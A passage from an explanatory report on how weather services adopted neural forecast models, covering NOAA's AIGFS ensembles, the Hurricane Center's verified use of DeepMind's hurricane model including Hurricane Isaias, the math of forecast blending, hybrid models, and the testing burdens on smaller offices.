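- AIGEFS is a neural ensemble of 31 forecasts. They start from the slightly different analyses that NOAA prepares for its physics-based ensemble, and they also use slightly different network weights, saved at different points in training. The spread therefore reflects some uncertainty about the model as well as about the starting conditions.
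- HGEFS pools those 31 forecasts with the 31 from the physics-based ensemble, which makes 62.

In October 2025, two months before the launch, Wang and colleagues called the neural ensemble's performance comparable to that of the physics-based one. NOAA's launch announcement, reprinted in insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025), was more favorable. In the early results it reported, the neural ensemble extended forecast skill by 18 to 24 hours, which would make a six-day forecast about as good as a five-day one had been. The two assessments may rest on different measures or versions. In both, the pooled ensemble did better than either of its halves.

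The stated weakness was in forecasting tropical cyclone intensity. AIGFS improved on the GFS for cyclone tracks five to six days ahead but was somewhat worse on intensity, and the pooled ensemble was worse on intensity than the physics-based ensemble alone. Pooling can understate the chance of a dangerous storm. Suppose 12 of the 31 physics-based forecasts show a major hurricane and none of the 31 neural ones do, because they all make the storm too weak. The physics-based ensemble gives a 39% chance and the pooled one gives 19%, so an emergency manager who acts at 30% would not act on the pooled forecast.

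NOAA changed the training to address this. Version 1.1 replaced point-by-point squared error with a score that compares whole maps by breaking them into waves of different lengths, which is meant to avoid the double penalty. It also used four more years of NOAA's own analyses and trained on forecasts out to 72 hours. According to the National Weather Service's *Implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Global Forecast System (AIGFS) upgrade (v1.1)* (2026), the changes together improve forecasts of cyclone intensity and rain and reduce blurring, but the notice gives no figures. NOAA's *Change Log* attributes the same score to version 1.0, released seven months earlier, and describes the resulting intensity forecasts as comparable to those of the GFS. The two documents therefore conflict on whether forecasts in early July already used the new score.

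David Michaud, the director of the Weather Service's Central Operations, issued the notice for version 1.1. It is dated 27 July at 3:20 p.m. Eastern, during hurricane season and about seven hours after the nominal start of the first upgraded run. Forecasters inside the agency may have known earlier, but other users who relied on the notice would have learned of the change after it took effect.

NOAA has a routine for judging models beyond their scores. Its Environmental Modeling Center's *Model Evaluation Group (MEG)* has met since 2012 to examine current and proposed models. The group works with the Weather Service's regions and gives weekly presentations on dangerous weather, systematic errors and models still in testing. NOAA also held a webinar on the neural models in the autumn before their launch, but it added public pages comparing the three systems with observations only on 17 June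 2026, six months after the launch, according to the National Weather Service's *Addition of AIGFS/AIGEFS/HGEFS model verification* (2026).

The physics-based GFS and its ensemble keep running as the fallback, and local offices still issue the warnings. Neural output now also reaches the public through the National Blend of Models, almost unedited for days 4 to 7. Manikin and Rudack expected a version of the blend with two neural models among its inputs in April 2026. It went into operation on 5 May, according to the National Weather Service's *Changes to NCEP Models and Implementation Dates to NOAAPORT*.

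### The Hurricane Center's first season with DeepMind's model

The National Hurricane Center issues a forecast of each tropical cyclone's path and strength every six hours, for up to five days ahead. It began using neural models in June 2025. One was a hurricane model that Google's engineers developed with the center's scientists and with researchers at Colorado State University (Michigan Public, 2025).

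Wallace Hogsett, then the center's science and operations officer, describes the process in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*. Staff and outside partners tested the tools before anyone used them for operational decisions. Forecasters then gained experience with them during the 2025 season and gradually began to use them as guidance. They could display DeepMind's forecasts beside NOAA's in an experimental version of their usual software. Forecasters decided how much weight to give the model for each storm.

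After each season the center compares every forecast with its best reconstruction of what the storm did. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives the results for 2025, the first season with AI models in real-time operations. It compares models only on forecasts that all of them made, so a model can't score better by having no forecast for a difficult storm. The consensus in the table is a weighted combination of several models.

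| Average error in 2025 | Official forecast | DeepMind | Corrected consensus | GFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic track, 1 day ahead (km) | 58 | 49 | 58 | 85 |
| Atlantic track, 3 days (km) | 151 | 123 | 162 | 238 |
| Atlantic track, 5 days (km) | 312 | 321 | 301 | 671 |
| Eastern Pacific track, 3 days (km) | 97 | 84 | 106 | 145 |
| Eastern Pacific track, 5 days (km) | 207 | 162 | 225 | 295 |
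| Atlantic wind speed, 3 days (km/h) | 27 | 27 | 33 | 48 |
| Eastern Pacific wind speed, 3 days (km/h) | 19 | 24 | 21 | 32 |

DeepMind's three-day track error in the Atlantic was 18% lower than the official forecast's, but its five-day error was slightly higher. In the eastern Pacific, its track forecasts were clearly more accurate than the official ones from two days ahead onwards. The official wind speed forecasts were about as accurate as DeepMind's in the Atlantic and more accurate in the eastern Pacific. Hogsett states that the official forecast surpasses any individual model. In 2025 that was true of eastern Pacific wind speed up to three days ahead, but not of three-day tracks in either ocean.

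The forecasters had the model's output and still did worse on those tracks, so with hindsight they should have followed it more closely, but they had no good way to know that in August. Among a dozen models, one will perform best in any season, partly by luck. The five-day Atlantic result also rests on only 59 forecasts, many made six hours apart for the same few storms, so it is weaker evidence than 59 independent forecasts would be.

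DeepMind's success in a second season is much stronger evidence than its first-season win, because everyone knew beforehand which model to watch. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026), the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry reports figures compiled by James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center. Through 6 September 2026, DeepMind's track forecasts beat all other publicly available guidance and the official forecast across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. Its lead over the official forecast reached 30% at five days, while the two predicted storm strength about equally well.

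Not all other neural models have matched it. WPLG Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) describes ECMWF's neural model as strong on tracks in 2025 but with no skill on intensity, meaning it did no better than a simple formula based on past storms. Its neural design doesn't fully explain this, since Cangialosi and colleagues found that ECMWF's physics-based global model also had little or no skill on intensity.

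Human forecasters did best with storms that strengthened suddenly. From 2023 to 2025, the center's forecasts caught more episodes of rapid strengthening than the guidance Cangialosi and colleagues compared them with, and had a higher critical success index. The clearest example is Hurricane Melissa, which hit Jamaica in October 2025 and killed 93 people across the Caribbean. Reinhart reports in *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges* that DeepMind's model was the best at forecasting the storm's track, comparable to the official forecast or slightly better. But the official forecasts of its strength beat all the guidance up to four days ahead and gave nearly three days' notice of a Category 5 landfall.

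### Hurricane Isaias

In early October 2026, physics-based models tended to predict that a storm in the Gulf would be weaker and slower and head for Louisiana or Mississippi, while neural models tended to predict a stronger, faster storm heading for Alabama or the Florida Panhandle. The storm, Hurricane Isaias, came ashore near Destin, in the Panhandle, on the evening of 9 October as a Category 2 hurricane.

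EconoTimes' *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East* (2026) outlines how the Hurricane Center handled the disagreement. At 11 a.m. on 7 October, about 58 hours before landfall, the center moved its forecast track east, though still west of both DeepMind's track and the corrected consensus. Because the guidance on the eastern side showed a stronger and faster storm, the center issued watches for wind and storm surge. By 11 p.m. it was issuing warnings, and its forecast continued to give greater weight to those two sources. The forecasters therefore moved towards the neural model in steps, and acted on the more dangerous possibility before they had fully shifted their own track to match it.

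Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, reports a preliminary comparison by HurriLab, a weather technology company. HurriLab used the fair energy score, which works like the CRPS but measures distances on a map and corrects for the advantage of larger ensembles. Google's models came first, followed by the neural ensembles of ECMWF and NOAA, with the physics-based ensembles a distant third. DeepMind predicted the landfall time to within a few hours three days ahead, while the physics-based ensembles were too far west and at least 24 hours late.

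A forecast that puts a hurricane's arrival too late gives people less time to evacuate. The Hurricane Center issues watches about 48 hours before it expects dangerous winds. If the winds arrived a day sooner than forecast, a family would have 24 hours instead of 48.

HurriLab's founder, Hogsett, led the adoption of AI models at the Hurricane Center before he left in 2026, so he has an interest in their success. The result also comes from only one storm, and when models disagree sharply on a storm, the one that does best tends to get attention. In *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026), the center's director, Michael Brennan, says DeepMind's model forecast the storm's track better, but the center's blended forecast did better on its strength.

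### Why forecasters blend, and when it stops helping

Brennan says the center uses a blend of the best models because every storm poses different problems. A blend can be better than its best ingredient, but only under certain conditions. Suppose two models forecast where a storm will cross the coast, with typical errors of $a$ and $b$, and their errors are unrelated. If the forecaster gives the first model a weight $w$ and the second $1-w$, the typical error of the blend is

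$$\sqrt{w^2a^2 + (1-w)^2b^2}.$$

If two models have independent errors of 60 km and 120 km, averaging them equally gives an error of 67 km, which is worse than using the better model alone. Giving the better model a weight of 0.8 reduces the error to 54 km, lower than either model's. The center's corrected consensus similarly weights each model by its past performance, and it also tries to remove each model's known biases.

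The gain from blending depends on the models making different errors. If the errors in this example had a correlation of 0.5, the best weight for the weaker model would be zero, so blending would not help. Hogsett argues that neural and physics-based models do make different kinds of error, which is a good reason to keep both even when one is usually better. That argument gives less support to blending several neural models trained on the same data.

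A weighting method of this kind also needs a track record, which a new model lacks, so forecasters have to choose its weight by judgement for the first season. A model that improves quickly has a similar problem, since its record describes an older version. Lowry told Meszaros that neural models get updates within months or even weeks, whereas physics-based models get them once a year at best.

The center's forecasters also keep the forecast steadier between updates. Models can swing from one run to the next, and a county that has started an evacuation can't reverse it every six hours. From 2023 to 2025, the official forecasts for four and five days ahead changed less between updates than those of the leading models that Cangialosi and colleagues compared. The forecasters also turn a track and a wind speed into storm surge, rain and wind at particular places, which Brennan considers the part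 people most need to pay attention to. His team also gives Google regular feedback on the model.

### The Met Office and hybrid models

The Met Office has been more cautious. In its 2026 survey it was still asking the public about potential AI forecasts. In the Met Office's *'AI enables collaboration at a deeper level'*, its chief AI officer, Kirstine Dale, says such forecasts must be verified, transparent and "demonstrably fit for purpose" before operational use. The panel she spoke on agreed that physics-based systems should be kept alongside AI in the coming years.

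A neural weather model can meet a transparency requirement if the service only has to publish the model's training data, scores and known faults, but no current model, even with attribution maps, lets a forecaster trace a forecast to its physical cause.

A hybrid is a way to use a neural model without depending on it for everything. The Met Office and Canada's weather service both entered one in the WMO comparison. Such a system can add a term to the physics-based model's equations that pulls only the large-scale flow towards the neural forecast:

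$$\frac{dx}{dt} = F(x) + \frac{x_N - x}{\tau}$$

Here $x$ is the large-scale part of a quantity such as temperature, $F$ stands for the physical equations, $x_N$ is the neural model's value at the same time and $\tau$ sets the strength of the pull. If the neural forecast is 3°C warmer than the physics-based one and $\tau$ is 12 hours, the added term alone would shrink the gap to about 1.1°C after 12 hours. The pull does not act on features smaller than a chosen size, so the physics-based model still produces its own showers and sea breezes.

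The hybrid has practical advantages for a forecast office. Its output has the same quantities, levels and time steps as before, so existing displays and warning tools continue to work. If the neural forecast doesn't arrive, operators can remove the term that uses it and run the physics-based model alone. Forecasters can also look for the physical cause of local rain, though not for why the neural model put the low-pressure system where it did. However, the hybrid saves no computing time, and it can reproduce the neural model's large-scale faults, as the Canadian one did when its forecasts cooled.

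### Trust without an explanation

Hurricane forecasters had no explanation of why DeepMind's model forecasts what it does. Lowry described the models to Meszaros as a black box: "We don't know why they might get a forecast right." Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, said the lack of reasons "makes us a little uncomfortable". Hogsett expected a more complete answer in a few years. The center used the model anyway and gave it more weight as its results came in.

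This is the best real-world evidence for the view that a good record can be enough. Forecasters likewise told Cains and colleagues that they wanted verification and knowledge of a model's faults more than details of how it weighted its inputs. This case is a better test than an interview because the forecasters were making decisions with consequences.

The model had other advantages besides its record. The center's scientists had helped to develop it, which is one of the conditions that Norwegian forecasters set, and other good models were always available for comparison. Few kinds of forecasting produce a public record faster. In 2025 the center issued 240 forecasts for Atlantic storms and 298 for the eastern Pacific, and scored them at several lead times. Satellites follow every storm, and aircraft fly into many of those that threaten land. US law requires the center to report its two-day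 Atlantic track error against a target. In 2025 the error was 99 km, against a target of 96 km.

The case also gives little evidence of how well the model would forecast a storm beyond anything on record. DeepMind's model has now forecast several Category 5 hurricanes, but the historical data also included Category 5 hurricanes.

### Why floods and tornadoes are harder

A flash flood may affect one valley for two hours. Suppose a forecast office has three a year and wants to know whether a new model detects more of them than the old one. Say the new model detects 75% of floods and the old one 60%, with 20% detected only by the new model and 5% only by the old. The office would need about 85 floods, or 28 years of data, to have an 80% chance of showing the difference. If all 122 local US offices had three floods a year and pooled their data, they would have enough in about three months. But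 the pooled result would be an average, so it couldn't show that the model fails in a steep valley with an unusual shape.

The outcomes are also harder to observe than a hurricane's landfall. A tornado that crosses empty fields at night may go unreported, so a correct warning goes into the record as a false alarm. A flooded road may have no gauge. Forecasters who learn from such a record could come to distrust a good model or rely on a bad one.

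A forecaster deciding on a tornado warning also has less time, only minutes, and works mainly from radar. The Hurricane Center had more than two days to watch the models converge on Isaias, with new forecasts every six hours. Global neural models can't fill the radar's role, because a tornado is far too small for a 28 km grid and too brief for six-hour steps. Local hazards need different models, and DeepMind's success with hurricane tracks doesn't show how well those work.

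In promising work on local hazards, researchers on NOAA's Warn-on-Forecast project trained machine-learning models to estimate the probability that a storm would bring a tornado, severe hail or damaging wind within a half-hour window. On data from 81 days of spring storms between 2017 and 2019, the models gave more reliable probabilities than simple thresholds did. The models process the output of a physics-based ensemble, so forecasters can still examine the simulated storm. That may make them the more sensible place to start for warnings, since forecasters can check the simulation when there are few past cases to go on.

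Explanations could matter more here than they do for hurricanes because feedback is scarcer. Forecasters can do without explanations when they get plenty of feedback, but otherwise an explanation is one of the few things they can use to judge a model. It must still accurately reflect how the model works and help forecasters make better decisions.

### What smaller offices lack

The Hurricane Center has a technology and science branch and specialists who write a long verification report every year, but a local office has forecasters on shift and often nobody whose job is to test models. The table of dates lists seven changes in 17 months, and an American office that also consults ECMWF would have needed to learn about six of them. *An assessment of how domain experts evaluate Machine Learning in operational meteorology* describes a 2021 US testbed survey whose participants stressed the need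 for comprehensive training and for products whose behaviour someone can explain, and a notice on the day of an upgrade provides neither.

Display software is also an obstacle. The Weather Service sends much of its data to offices over a broadcast feed called NOAAPORT. Its list of model changes shows "No Changes" to that feed for the launch of the neural models in December 2025, which suggests that offices had to get the new output some other way. The July 2026 notice points users to files on a NOAA web server. A forecaster with a line of storms approaching is unlikely to open another window, download a file and compare it by eye with maps in the main system. Norwegian forecasters asked for neural output in the same software as everything else, and in a small office that may determine whether anyone uses it. Larger centres can have delivery problems too. Cangialosi and colleagues note that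 some AI models weren't consistently available in time for routine use in 2025, and DeepMind's was unavailable for the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern Pacific.

Smaller national services depend on models built elsewhere, as most of them did before neural models. According to its account of its machine-learning services, ECMWF releases AIFS output as open data, publishes the trained network, and offers training materials and access to graphics processors. A weather service without a supercomputer can therefore run a leading global model itself. It still needs ECMWF's analysis to start each forecast, so an upgrade at ECMWF can worsen the forecasts from the service's copy of the network.

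The largest services share this dependence. NOAA built AIGFS from GraphCast, a Google network trained on ECMWF's data, and the Hurricane Center's best model for forecasting hurricane tracks belongs to Google, which brings the accountability problems of private ownership. But NOAA had physics-based models to fall back on and the staff to retrain GraphCast. A small service that dropped its own regional model to save money would have neither.

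Several small services with similar terrain could share the work of testing AIFS, ECMWF's neural model. One person could score its forecasts against observations from all their stations, write a one-page list of its faults for each season, and update the lists whenever ECMWF announces a new version. Each service would pay a fraction of a salary, and a forecaster on a night shift could check the list before trusting an unusual forecast.
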